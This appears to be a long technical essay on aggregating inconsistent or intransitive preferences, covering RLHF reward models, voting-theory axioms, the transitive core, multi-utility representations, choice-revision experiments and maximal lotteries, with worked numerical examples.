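Reward models usually learn from many people, and the Bradley-Terry model treats their disagreements as noise too. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls anything that influences the answers but is missing from the model's input "hidden context". This could be who gave the answer, which criterion they applied, or the mood of a single person whose ranking changes. The paper proves that standard preference learning combines these hidden contexts by Borda count, which in effect ranks options by their average win rate.

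*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the consequences with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Across their pairwise comparisons, red wins 7, blue 6 and green 2, so red comes first even though a majority prefers blue to both other colours. The fitted utilities predict that 58 percent prefer red to blue, when only 40 percent do.

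One can defend red as a compromise, since nobody ranks it last and two people rank blue last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this preference for consensus may explain why some language models feel like a "safe average". But red wins only because green is on the list. Without green, blue wins by three votes to two. Everyone ranks green immediately below red, as they might rank a slightly darker red, so anyone who wanted red to win could add a near-copy of it to the list.

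The result also depends on how often we ask each question. If we ask about red and blue exactly twice as often as about each of the other pairs, red and blue tie. If we ask about them more often than that, blue comes first. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* warns that developers may unintentionally change the voting rule by collecting more comparisons of certain kinds of response, such as long or controversial ones. The chapter also connects the Borda count to direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

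Raters can exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. In *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk on the hidden context research, one of the researchers notes that raters have an incentive to do this. For example, the three people who like blue best could claim to prefer green to red. Blue would then win 6 comparisons, green 5 and red only 4.

*Distributional Preference Learning* proposes estimating a range of utilities for each option instead of one number. A wide range can reveal hidden context, and developers can use it to avoid responses that some people would find very bad. But *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise answers can't identify the different types of rater, and that identifying them requires rankings of at least three responses. For example, suppose half of one group ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A.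 In a second group, half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. Every pair splits evenly in both groups, even though everyone's second choice is B in the first group and A in the second.

### Majorities and unanimous raters overruled

Ge and colleagues judge reward learning by two standards from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers x to y, x gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority's pairwise preferences form a ranking that the reward model can produce, the model produces it.

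The colours example shows that the Bradley-Terry model can fail the second standard. The majority verdicts form the ranking blue, red, green, but the model ranks red first. The model meets the first standard if it is free to assign any score to each response and all raters have ranked all the responses. If everyone prefers x to y, x beats more responses than y in each person's ranking, so x has more wins in total.

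Reward models can't set each response's score independently, because they calculate scores from features of the text. Ge and colleagues study the simplest case, where the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. They prove that any method minimising a convex loss of the usual kind can then fail both standards, even when each rater's ranking also comes from such a sum.

Their proof starts with three responses whose two features are a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). Suppose 11 of 15 raters value the sum of the two features, and so rank them a, b, c. The other 4 value having as little as possible of the first feature, and rank them c, b, a. The fit then works out as follows:

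1. The best rewards are 2 ln 2 for a, ln 2 for b and 0 for c. They give a win rates of 2/3 and 4/5, which add up to the observed 22/15.
2. Only one weighted sum produces these rewards, ln 2 times the first feature. The second feature gets a weight of zero, although most raters care about it.
3. Now give each response a near-copy, which hardly changes the fit. Put the copy of c at (−0.01, 0.02). The large group prefers it to c because its features add up to 0.01, and the small group prefers it because its first feature is lower.
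4. The copy's reward is about −0.007, so it ranks below c although all 15 raters prefer it.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) attributes the failure to a limit on the weights, which can't grow indefinitely because very large rewards in either direction increase the loss where raters disagree. The fit uses these limited weights for comparisons that are common or involve big differences, so a tiny difference on which everyone agrees has little influence.

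The same failure can occur with a single rater if we limit the size of the weights directly. Suppose her utility is half the first feature plus the second, so she ranks a = (1, 0) above c = (−0.01, 0.01) above b = (0, 0). If the weights must form a vector of length 1, the best fit puts nearly all of it on the first feature, because a differs from the others mainly in that feature. The fitted model then ranks b above c. A penalty on large weights can have the same effect. The standard remedy for infinite utilities can therefore make a linear reward model contradict preferences that were consistent.

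More flexible models don't remove the problem in general. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that polynomial rewards of any fixed degree can fail both standards, and that small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights can fail Pareto optimality. But their polynomial example needs more responses as the degree rises, from 8 for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10, so a developer with a fixed set of comparisons could escape it by using a flexible enough model. Hollender and Kraiczy also show that linear rewards meet Pareto optimality if the comparisons are spread evenly over all directions and have equal lengths, though these rewards can still contradict majority verdicts. Real datasets don't meet these conditions, but the result suggests that choosing comparisons carefully might help.

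The theorems show that failures are possible but not how often they happen. Nasipuri and colleagues measured their frequency on the Habermas Machine dataset, in which groups of five people ranked four statements written by a language model. They combined 500 of these groups and described each of the 2,000 statements with 768 features. A linear Bradley-Terry model reversed 2.2 percent of the unanimous verdicts and 22.7 percent of the other majority verdicts, or 17.5 percent overall. Their own method reversed 1.4 percent overall. It first drops some non-unanimous majority verdicts to break any cycles. It then searches for weights that agree with the remaining verdicts, and allows individual statements to deviate from the weighted sum with a penalty.

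This comparison favours their method, which was fitted to the same statements and tries to minimise the same reversals that they counted. It shows that some weights fit nearly all these verdicts and that minimising the Bradley-Terry loss didn't produce them, but it doesn't show which model would do better on new statements.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works so well in practice if it violates such basic standards, and answer that it does respect majorities under mild assumptions. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), the assumption is that a single person judges each comparison. The majority verdict on a pair is then that person's answer. If these answers form a ranking and the model can give every response any score, each response wins one comparison fewer than the one above it, so the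 fit reproduces the ranking. But one person's answer may differ from what most raters would have said, so this result protects majorities less than it seems to.

### Models that can predict a cycle

A model can represent cycles instead of treating them as noise. For example, a network can take both responses as input and predict which one people will prefer. This approach can represent any pattern of preferences, but ranking K responses takes on the order of K² evaluations because each pair must be evaluated separately.

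The General Preference Model, which researchers proposed for language models in 2025, avoids this cost by giving each response a vector v(x) and scoring pairs by

s(x, y) = v(x)ᵀ W v(y), with Wᵀ = −W.

The score is skew-symmetric, like Shafer's and Fishburn's pairwise functions, and the logistic function turns it into a probability. If the vectors are two-dimensional and have length 1, each response is a point on a circle, and x beats y if the shorter way round from x to y is, say, anticlockwise. Three points spaced evenly around the circle therefore form a cycle.

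The two-dimensional model therefore can't represent D, which loses to all three, because any fourth point on the circle beats at least one of them. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove a related result for an option that beats every member of a cycle. With more dimensions, the model can represent such an option in some cases, but for any fixed number of dimensions, there is some cycle for which it can't.

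They therefore combine the two models:

s(x, y) = r(x) − r(y) + v(x)ᵀ W v(y).

The rewards r can put one option above or below a whole cycle, and the vectors describe the cycle itself. HodgeRank similarly splits margins into score differences and a remainder. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) also uses Hodge theory to add intransitive preferences to the Bradley-Terry model. For A, B and C, the combined formula matches all three observed frequencies exactly with rewards of 0.33, −0.18 and −0.15 and a cyclic part of 0.88 in each comparison.

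Huang and colleagues first tested their model on artificial data with four responses per question, three in a cycle and one that beats them all. The models first learned to recognise the best response, which raised their accuracy from about 50 to 75 percent, and then learned the cycle, which raised it towards 100 percent. The combined model learned to recognise the best response faster than a four-dimensional General Preference Model and ended with higher accuracy, while the two-dimensional version failed to learn the cycle. A utility function can get at most five of the six pairs right, or 83 percent.

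On a standard test of reward models, RewardBench 2, the gains were much smaller. Huang and colleagues trained all three types of model on the same set of preference comparisons, starting from two different language models:

| Average accuracy | Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General Preference Model, better version | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| Combined model, better version | 57.6% | 71.0% |

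The combined model gained 1.7 percentage points over Bradley-Terry in one case and 0.9 in the other. Other design choices mattered about as much. With Gemma, changing the General Preference Model's number of dimensions moved its average by 1.1 points. With Llama, removing the rule that the combined model's vectors must have length 1 raised the larger version's average to 71.3 percent, higher than that of any complete model.

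Huang and colleagues emphasize the questions with several equally good answers, where their model scored 74.5 percent with Llama and Bradley-Terry scored 73.5 percent. The scores in this category are all multiples of 1/102, which suggests that it has 102 questions and that their model got one more right. Most of the test also involves picking the best of four responses, which a model can do without predicting any cycles, so the test can't measure how much of the gain comes from representing circular preferences.

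We also can't take the rewards r from the combined model as a utility function. The model cleanly separates the ordinary ranking from the cyclic part only if the vectors average zero, and in one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues conclude that the cyclic part may also contain some of the ordinary ranking.

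## Keeping the undisputed approvals and asking about the rest

Counting reversals, least squares and statistical fitting are all meant to rank every option, even where the agent's approvals conflict. A more cautious approach keeps the approvals that nothing contradicts, then leaves the other pairs unranked or asks the agent about them. If the agent's only problem is missing verdicts, all its approvals can stay.

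### When every approval can stay

In 1930 Edward Szpilrajn proved that any transitive set of strict approvals, with no option approved over itself, extends to a ranking of all the options. If the agent has no verdict on x and y, we can approve x, and everything above x, over y and everything below y. This could contradict an earlier approval only if the agent had already approved y over x, and it hadn't. We repeat this until every pair is ranked. With infinitely many options, the proof needs the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that guarantees the ranking exists without giving a way to find it.

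We could just as well have approved y over x. Every gap is therefore filled one way in some extensions and the opposite way in others, so the extensions agree only on the approvals we started with. The woman with the job offers prefers the better-paid teaching job to the original one but can't compare either with nursing. Nursing can go first, second or third in her ranking, so she has three extensions, which agree only on her preference for the better-paid teaching job over the original one.

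Extra assumptions can settle some missing comparisons the same way in every extension. Cailloux and Destercke describe a method that collects all the models consistent with what someone has said and keeps only the conclusions they share. Suppose a buyer prefers an option scored (0, 0, 2) on three criteria to one scored (0, 4, 0), and we assume that a criterion on which two options tie never affects her choice. Then she must prefer (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0). We still can't tell how she would rank (1, 1, 1) against (0, 2, 2).

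Szpilrajn's theorem assumes transitivity. In 1976 the economist Kotaro Suzumura found the exact condition for relations that may lack it and may include indifferences. Some complete ordering keeps every "at least as good as" verdict, and keeps every strict approval strict, exactly when no cycle of "at least as good as" verdicts contains a strict approval. The argument for finitely many options has two parts:

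- If such a cycle contains A ≻ B, the rest of it leads from B back to A. Any transitive ordering that keeps those verdicts must rank B at least as high as A, so it can't keep A strictly above B.
- If there is no such cycle, options that lie on a common cycle are linked only by indifferences. We can treat each group of them as a single option. The groups then form no cycles, so we can number them from the top down.

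An agent that approves A over B and B over C, but has no verdict on A versus C, violates transitivity but still meets the condition. The walker who finds 20 minutes as good as 22 and 22 as good as 24, but prefers 20 to 24, fails the condition.

### Keeping what nothing contradicts

When an agent fails Suzumura's condition, we have to drop some of its verdicts. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed keeping only unambiguous choices. On their definition, an agent unambiguously chooses x over y if it never chooses y when x is available, however we present the options. The man in the epidemic example ranks the programmes S, S⁻, R when he reads about lives saved and R, S, S⁻ when he reads about deaths. Their rule keeps his preference for S over S⁻, which he holds under both wordings, and leaves R unranked against either.

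In the sixty answers, the agent unambiguously chose A, B and C over D. The rule keeps only these three approvals, because the agent gave at least two dissenting answers about every other pair. But if its answers about A, B and C had formed the same circle every time, all three approvals in the circle would count as unambiguous. Nishimura (2018) points out in *The transitive core* that Bernheim and Rangel's relation need not be transitive when the agent has only chosen between pairs.

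A choice from all three options would break the circle. Suppose the agent always approves A over B, B over C and C over A, but picks A when we offer all three. Because it chose A when C was available, C over A is no longer unambiguous. The remaining approvals, A over B and B over C, meet Suzumura's condition and extend to the ranking A, B, C. If the agent had picked B from the three, the same steps would have given B, C, A.

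Nishimura's own method needs only pairwise verdicts, but it needs one for every pair. His transitive core keeps the verdict that x is at least as good as y exactly when, for every option z,

z ≽ x implies z ≽ y, and y ≽ z implies x ≽ z.

The core keeps x over y only if everything at least as good as x is also at least as good as y, and x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as. A single option that violates either requirement removes the verdict. In the example, C beats A but loses to B, so the core drops A over B. By the same reasoning, A removes B over C, and B removes C over A. Nothing conflicts with the three approvals over D, so they stay.

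The result here is the same as for unambiguous choice, but the reasons differ. Bernheim and Rangel's rule drops A over B because the agent chose B twice. The core uses only the majority verdicts and drops A over B because of C. If the agent had preferred A to C by 6 answers to 4, the core would have kept the whole ranking A, B, C, D, while Bernheim and Rangel's rule would still have kept only the approvals over D.

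The core can also turn a tie into a ranking. The walker finds 22 minutes as good as 24, but prefers 20 to 24 and not to 22. This is indirect evidence that 22 is better than 24, and the core uses it:

| Verdicts | What the transitive core keeps |
|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, C over A, and all three over D | A, B and C over D |
| A, B, C, D in that order, except D over A | B over C |
| 20 minutes as good as 22, 22 as good as 24, 20 over 24 | 20 over 22 over 24 |

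More generally, suppose someone notices a difference in utility only when it exceeds some threshold. Nishimura proves that the core recovers the full underlying ranking if utility varies continuously and its range is more than twice the threshold. The self-torturer's indirect evidence about neighbouring settings is of this kind.

Nishimura supports the definition with a theorem. With at least four conceivable options, it is the only method that always returns a transitive relation and meets six requirements:

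- It never infers that x is at least as good as y unless the agent's own verdict agrees.
- It keeps every verdict that belongs to no cycle.
- Renaming the options makes no difference.
- Turning all the agent's verdicts around turns all the inferences around.
- An inference from a large set of options still holds when we look at only some of them.
- An inference that holds in every set of three containing x and y also holds overall.

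The first three already explain why a strict cycle of three options loses all its approvals. These approvals differ only in the options' names, so a method must keep all of them or none. It can't keep all of them, because the result wouldn't be transitive.

This caution discards many verdicts. Suppose an agent ranks ten options consistently, except that it approves the last over the first. Reversing that approval would leave the other 44 intact, but the core drops every verdict that involves the first or the last option and keeps only 28 of the 45. Deleting every approval that belongs to a cycle would remove all 45. In the main example, the core does not help the agent choose among A, B and C, the only options it has difficulty choosing between.

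But the comparisons the core keeps are reliable in one sense. If the agent has a strict verdict on every pair, a ranking with the fewest reversals never contradicts the core. If it placed y above x when the core had x over y, swapping them would leave fewer reversals. Nishimura shows that scoring each option by the number of options it is at least as good as also never contradicts the core, so this score is a utility function that agrees with everything the core keeps. Least squares can contradict the core. In the earlier example, least squares put B first although the agent approved A over both B and C, while the core keeps the ranking A, B, C.

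The definition works less well when verdicts are missing. If an agent approves A over B and B over C but has no verdict on A and C, the definition removes both approvals, even though they don't conflict. Nishimura proves that no method meets all six requirements once missing verdicts are allowed, and he leaves finding a good method for that case as an open problem. So the extension theorem is the better tool for an agent whose approvals have gaps but meet Suzumura's condition.

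*Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok, 2018) keeps the disputed verdicts. It describes an agent by two relations. The first contains the rankings that are obvious to the agent, and is transitive but may have gaps. The second contains the agent's actual pairwise choices, and has no gaps but may have cycles. The choices must include the obvious rankings and be transitive in combination with them. For example, if x is obviously better than y and the agent chooses y over z, it must choose x over z. The transitive core is the largest set of obvious rankings that a given set of choices allows.

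In *The Rational Core of Preference Relations*, Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok (2018) also require the preferences they keep over lotteries to satisfy the independence axiom. Neither Allais choice can then be kept, because under independence each choice implies the reverse of the other.

### Several utility functions instead of one

No single utility function can reproduce a relation that leaves some pairs unranked, but a set of functions sometimes can. We count x as at least as good as y when every function gives x at least as high a number as y, and leave the pair unranked when some functions give x the higher number and others give it to y. On a finite set, this works for every transitive relation in which each option is at least as good as itself, because the comparisons shared by all the complete rankings that extend the relation are exactly the original ones.

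In 1962 Robert Aumann studied preferences over lotteries without assuming completeness. He kept close versions of the other expected-utility axioms and found that there is still a single utility function whose averages agree with every strict approval, though it also ranks pairs the agent leaves open. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok recovered the whole relation by using a set of utility functions. If an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy transitivity, independence and a strong form of continuity, there is a set for which one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives the first at least as high an average as the second.

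Two functions could describe the woman with the job offers:

| | Nursing | Teaching | Better-paid teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Second function | 4 | 1 | 2 |

When comparing single jobs, the two utility functions agree only that the better-paid teaching job is better than the original one. They also agree about some gambles. A coin toss between nursing and better-paid teaching averages 2.5 on the first function and 3 on the second. Both functions rank this above the original teaching job, so she prefers the coin toss to that job even though she can't compare the job with nursing.

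We could add the two functions to get a single utility function. With equal weights, better-paid teaching comes first by 6 to 5. If we double the weight of the second function, nursing comes first by 9 to 8. Both sums respect her one strict approval, and nothing she has said determines which weights to use.

Several functions can also describe what remains of a contradictory relation. Nishimura considers someone who discounts later payments inconsistently. Suppose she takes 10 percent off for any delay of a year or more. She finds $85 now as good as $94.44 next year, prefers $94.44 next year to $95 the year after, and prefers $95 in two years to $85 now. The core ranks two payments only when she would rank them the same way from every date. Valued from today, $95 in two years is worth $85.50, which is more than $85. Valued from next year, it is also worth $85.50, but $85 paid today is worth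 $94.44. The core therefore doesn't rank these two payments, but it does rank $100 in two years above $81 now.

A group's approvals can also be intransitive if its members share a utility function but hold different beliefs, and the group approves any plan that at least one member expects to do better. Nishimura proves that the transitive core keeps exactly the comparisons on which all the members agree. An outsider could work these out from the group's choices without knowing anyone's beliefs.

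*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) treats the functions as members of a committee inside the agent. The committee accepts a change only if no member loses by it, so when members disagree about a change, the agent keeps what it has. For example, one member might want pepperoni on a pizza and the other mushrooms. The committee would refuse to swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse, but would swap either for a pizza with both.

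Reproducing a relation can require a large committee. Suppose there are three starters and three desserts, each numbered 1 to 3, and the agent approves each starter over the two desserts with other numbers but can't compare it with the dessert of the same number. For every number, some member must rank the dessert above its matching starter. No member can do this for two numbers, such as 1 and 2, because they would have to rank dessert 1 above starter 1, starter 1 above dessert 2, dessert 2 above starter 2, and starter 2 above dessert 1, which is a cycle. The committee therefore needs at least three members, and with a hundred starters and a hundred desserts it would need at least a hundred.

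One reader worried that we learn little about what is inside an agent by calling any set of incomplete preferences a committee. Wentworth replied that the absence of cycles is a strong restriction on behaviour, and that systems actually built from such members would satisfy it automatically. That explains why a committee might be a good design, but an observer can't infer from an agent's choices that it has one. The essay also covers only outcomes that are certain and leaves uncertainty as an open problem.

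Wentworth later changed his mind about how stable these committees are. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) he argues that the members can often gain by agreeing in advance to complete their preferences. John and David, who share a pizza, rate three toppings as follows:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |

John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose they have a 20 percent chance of starting with mushroom and being offered anchovy, and an 80 percent chance of starting with anchovy and being offered pepperoni. If both keep their vetoes, David's expected utility is 2.6 and John's is 1.2. If both give them up, David's falls to 2.2. But if John gives up his veto and David gives up his with a probability of one quarter, David's expected utility is 2.8 and John's is 1.4,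 because the chance of ending with anchovy is still 80 percent and the other 20 percent moves from mushroom to pepperoni.

Wentworth concludes that such committees tend to turn into single utility maximisers. He lists several weak points in the argument, including that the members look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and that they may disagree about which offers to expect. Even if the argument succeeds, the contract is an odd way to learn what the agent wants. The members' preferences stay the same throughout, while the probability of one quarter comes from the offers they expect, and a random draw decides which ranking they follow.

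None of these committees can reproduce a cycle, because unanimity among consistent rankings is always transitive. Hiroki Nishimura and Efe Ok extended the idea in 2016, in *Utility representation of an incomplete and nontransitive preference relation*. They use a collection of committees, and count x as at least as good as y when at least one committee unanimously agrees:

x ≽ y exactly when, for some committee U in the collection, u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

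The only requirement is that every option is at least as good as itself. If the relation is also continuous and the options form a compact metric space (roughly, a closed and bounded one), the functions can be continuous too.

Three committees of two members reproduce the cycle of A, B and C:

| Committee | Members' rankings | What they agree on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABC and CAB | A over B |
| 2 | ABC and BCA | B over C |
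| 3 | BCA and CAB | C over A |

This describes the cycle using utilities but doesn't reduce it to one utility function. The agent still has no best option among the three, and we can't merge the committees without deciding which approval to overrule. On a finite set, every pattern of strict approvals, indifferences and gaps can be represented this way, so we can't use the representation's existence to judge whether the agent is close to consistent.

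### Asking people to revise their choices

If the cautious procedures leave a pair open, the agent may be able to settle it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether people want to repair their own contradictions. Their 110 laboratory participants, mostly students, went through three stages:

1. They saw six rules of rational choice, including transitivity, drawn with coloured circles that stood for unspecified lotteries. For each rule, they could let it make a choice for them or make the choice themselves. They also saw a reversed version of each rule, such as "if A beats B and B beats C, then C beats A", to check whether they would accept any rule the experimenters offered.
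2. They chose between lotteries that earlier studies had found likely to produce violations.
3. They saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their own choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave the conflict alone.

Any of these decisions could determine what they were paid. In the first stage, 83 percent accepted transitivity and 11 percent accepted its reversed version. Accepting transitivity didn't prevent violations, since 43 percent of those who accepted it went on to break it. They dealt with the conflicts as follows:

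| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left it inconsistent | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Reversed transitivity | 22 | 0% | 50% | 23% | 27% |

"Other" covers people who changed both, or who changed their choices and were still inconsistent. The contrast between transitivity and its reversed version suggests that people weren't just following whichever rule they were shown. But participants saw only conflicts with rules they had accepted, so the 66 percent figure leaves out anyone who rejected transitivity at the start.

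A follow-up experiment with 500 people online gives some reason for doubt, though it tested the independence axiom rather than transitivity. Participants who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning changed their choices to fit the axiom in 36 percent of cases and dropped the axiom in 17 percent. Those who scored above average changed their choices and dropped the axiom about equally often. Some participants may therefore have revised their choices more out of deference to a rule than from a considered judgement about the lotteries.

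Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original laboratory data rule by rule. They found robust evidence that people see violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules: transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the second rule, someone who picks an option from three should also pick it from any two of them that include it. Their new experiment, with 451 people, supported the original results but covered only this second rule, so the evidence on transitivity still comes from the 41 conflicts.

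Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) reached a very different conclusion with a modified design in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*. They left out the reversed rules, which might have made the ordinary ones look better by comparison. They let participants revise all the choices related to a rule together, whether or not anything conflicted. They also chose lotteries that gave people a reason to break the rules. In one pair, the lottery with the better overall chances pays nothing in a case where the other pays €30, so someone might avoid it for fear of regret.

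Among the violations that could be classified clearly, about 70 percent were intentional, meaning the participant kept the choices and in the end did not endorse the rule. About 30 percent were mistakes. Intentional violations also outnumbered mistakes among violations of transitivity alone.

Both results can be right, because the two studies gave people different kinds of contradiction. A cycle caused by carelessness may disappear when the person notices it, while one that comes from wanting to avoid regret may remain. No calculation from the original answers can tell these cycles apart. Asking people to revise their answers can help, though it doesn't guarantee a consistent ranking.

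### Choosing which earlier approval to give up

Repairing a cycle requires deciding where to break it. *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (Haret and Wallner, 2021) adapts a theory of how to revise beliefs, named after its inventors Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. In this approach, an agent who has a consistent ranking and must accept a new preference should keep as much of the old ranking as possible.

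Suppose an agent ranks A, B, C, D and then learns that it should prefer C to A. It can't keep both A over B and B over C. Haret and Wallner's procedure uses a second ranking, which orders the old comparisons between neighbours by importance:

1. Accept C over A, together with every old comparison that is in no cycle with it. Here A, B and C all stay above D.
2. Add the most important of the remaining comparisons. If this is A over B, the ranking becomes C, A, B, D.
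3. Try the next one, B over C. It would create a cycle, so leave it out.

If B over C were more important, the result would be B, C, A, D. If the two were equally important, the agent would give up both and no longer rank B against A or C. Haret and Wallner prove that any method of revision that meets their conditions works as if it followed such a ranking of comparisons. The conditions make the agent's revisions consistent with one another, but the agent still has to supply the ranking. Repeated revision can also fail, because the procedure must start from a complete ranking of the options and may return one with gaps. There are no gaps if no two comparisons are equally important.

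In 2019 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a more ambitious programme for combining a person's preferences into a utility function. He starts from partial preferences, judgements between imagined situations that differ in only a few ways. An investigator could find these by asking hypothetical questions short enough not to change the person's values. Armstrong weights each partial preference by how strongly the person holds it. The person's preferences about their preferences can then raise or lower these weights, or influence the procedure itself. Armstrong hoped for an adequate utility function and did not claim there was a single correct one.

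This could help the gambling addict, whose nearest ranking may well put the casino above staying at home. Suppose his preference for the casino has a weight of 9 and his preference for staying at home a weight of 4, and he wishes he cared less about gambling. If this wish reduces the first weight to 3, the result favours staying at home, but if it reduces the weight only to 5, the result still favours the casino. So we need to know how much his wish should count as well as its direction. He might have a further preference about that, and it might conflict with others, so at some point the procedure needs a rule that doesn't come from him.

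### Whether the questions determine the answer

An obvious objection to all these methods is that different questions, or the same questions in a different order, might have produced a different result. *Choice and individual welfare* (Chambers and Hayashi, 2008) gives an example. You want to buy a gift for a friend who chose x when offered x and y, but chose y when offered x, y and z. Her choices alone don't settle whether to give her x, which won the direct comparison, or y, which won against more alternatives.

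Chambers and Hayashi prove that the problem affects every method that turns choice frequencies into a complete ranking and meets a few conditions. The main condition is that if two sets of data each favour x over y, any mixture of them must too. Every such method adds up the choice frequencies, with a fixed weight for each possible choice in each situation. Anyone who uses one must therefore decide, before seeing any data, how much each choice should count. Least squares is such a method when the agent has answered about every pair equally often, since each option's score is then its average margin.

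They use the frequency of each choice instead of the raw count, so asking a question more often doesn't give it more weight. But weighting the questions equally is still a decision, and no weighting can correct for answers that depend on how we asked, as with the polluted beach.

The transitive core is less exposed to this objection. It uses all the answers at once, so the order of the questions matters only if it changed what the agent said. The choice of options does matter, since the core would have kept A over B if we had asked only about those two, and adding C removes that verdict. However, adding an option can never reverse a strict verdict, because it can remove "at least as good as" verdicts between the old options but cannot create them. Under least squares, by contrast, replacing D with E moved A from first place to last among the original three.

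Revision is more vulnerable, because each answer changes the agent's starting point for the next question. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants each conflict separately and didn't follow up when repairing one created another. People may also tire. In a version that charged participants $1 to make their own choice, they left 33 percent of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to repair violations of a rule and 65 percent at their last.

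We can test the effect of order with Haret and Wallner's procedure. Suppose an agent learns the three approvals in our example one at a time, always accepts the latest, and gives up whichever earlier approval had the smaller margin:

| Approval learned last | Approval given up | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | B over C | C, A, B |
| B over C | C over A | A, B, C |
| A over B | C over A | A, B, C |

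The same three approvals with the same margins can therefore put either A or C first. If the agent considered all three together and gave up the one with the smallest margin, it would always get A, B, C. If it has to answer one question at a time, we could work through every order of the questions and keep only the preferences that all the results share. Here, they share only A over B, which the transitive core dropped.

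## Acting on contradictory approvals without converting them

The cautious methods leave A, B and C unranked, and any ranking of them contradicts at least one approval. An agent that still has to choose can use a lottery. With the right probabilities, the agent will not on average approve any other option or lottery over the one it uses.

### Approvals as payoffs

The equilibrium rule is based on a game in which two players each secretly name an option. If the first names x and the second names y, the second pays the first the margin m(x, y). If the margin is negative, the first pays instead. When the options form a cycle, the game works like rock-paper-scissors, because a player who always names the same option will lose to an opponent who names the one that beats it. Both players therefore choose at random. In an equilibrium, neither can do better by changing only her own probabilities.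 Under this rule, the agent picks options with the equilibrium probabilities.

Formally, the agent looks for probabilities p such that

Σ_x p(x) m(x, y) ≥ 0 for every option y.

*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* notes that John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a solution exists. By this theorem, the highest average payment the first player can guarantee herself equals the lowest to which the second player can limit her. That payment must be zero because the two players are in the same position. Linear programming finds the probabilities quickly, even for tables too large for an exact Slater ordering.

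When three options form a cycle, each one's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the sixty answers, these margins are 4 for A, 2 for B and 6 for C. Dividing by their total of 12 gives A a probability of 1/3, B 1/6 and C 1/2. D gets 0. We can check the result against each option:

| Alternative | Average margin of the mixture over it |
|---|---|
| A | 1/6 × (−6) + 1/2 × 2 = 0 |
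| B | 1/3 × 6 + 1/2 × (−4) = 0 |
| C | 1/3 × (−2) + 1/6 × 4 = 0 |
| D | 1/3 × 10 + 1/6 × 10 + 1/2 × 10 = 10 |

No option beats the mixture on average. No other lottery does either, because its result would be an average of these four rows.

If the margins are differences in utility, the rule maximises utility. The mixture's average margin over y is its expected utility minus u(y). The rule requires this to be at least zero for every y, including the best option, so the mixture can contain only the best options. If one option beats all the others, the rule picks it, whatever the other margins are. In the earlier example, the agent approved A over both B and C, but least squares put B first. The equilibrium rule chooses A.

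### One rule with several names

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) traces the rule to Germain Kreweras, who proposed a version for elections in 1965. His version uses only the direction of each majority, so it would give A, B and C a third each. Three groups of researchers independently rediscovered it between 1992 and 1995. In 1984, Fishburn proposed the version with margins, whose solutions are now called maximal lotteries. If the margins measure a single agent's strength of preference, the same lottery is that agent's best choice under Fishburn's pairwise utility theory.

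Brandl and Brandt prove that, given some technical assumptions, this is the only voting rule that meets two conditions:

- If two groups of voters would each accept a lottery, the combined group accepts it too. The rule meets this condition because the groups' margins add up, so an average that is at least zero in both groups is at least zero in the total.
- If we replace an option with several close variants, the other options keep their probabilities. The variants divide the original option's probability as the rule would if they were the only options.

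The second condition prevents the outcome in the colours example, where red came first because green, a near-copy of it, was on the list. The equilibrium rule picks blue, which a majority prefers to each of the others. No rule that only names a winner, or a set of tied winners, meets both conditions. But the theorem is about voters who each have a consistent ranking, so it supports the rule for elections more than for a single agent whose approvals form a cycle.

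Computer scientists reached the same rule while studying programs that learn from comparisons. A search engine can't easily ask people to score its results, but it can combine two rankings of documents on one page and see which one users favour. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) dropped the assumption, made in most earlier work, that one action beats all the others. They looked instead for a randomised choice with at least an even chance against every action, which they named a von Neumann winner. They also applied the idea to policies, which choose an action according to the circumstances, such as who is searching. A policy that wins at least half its contests overall may still lose most of them for a particular kind of user.

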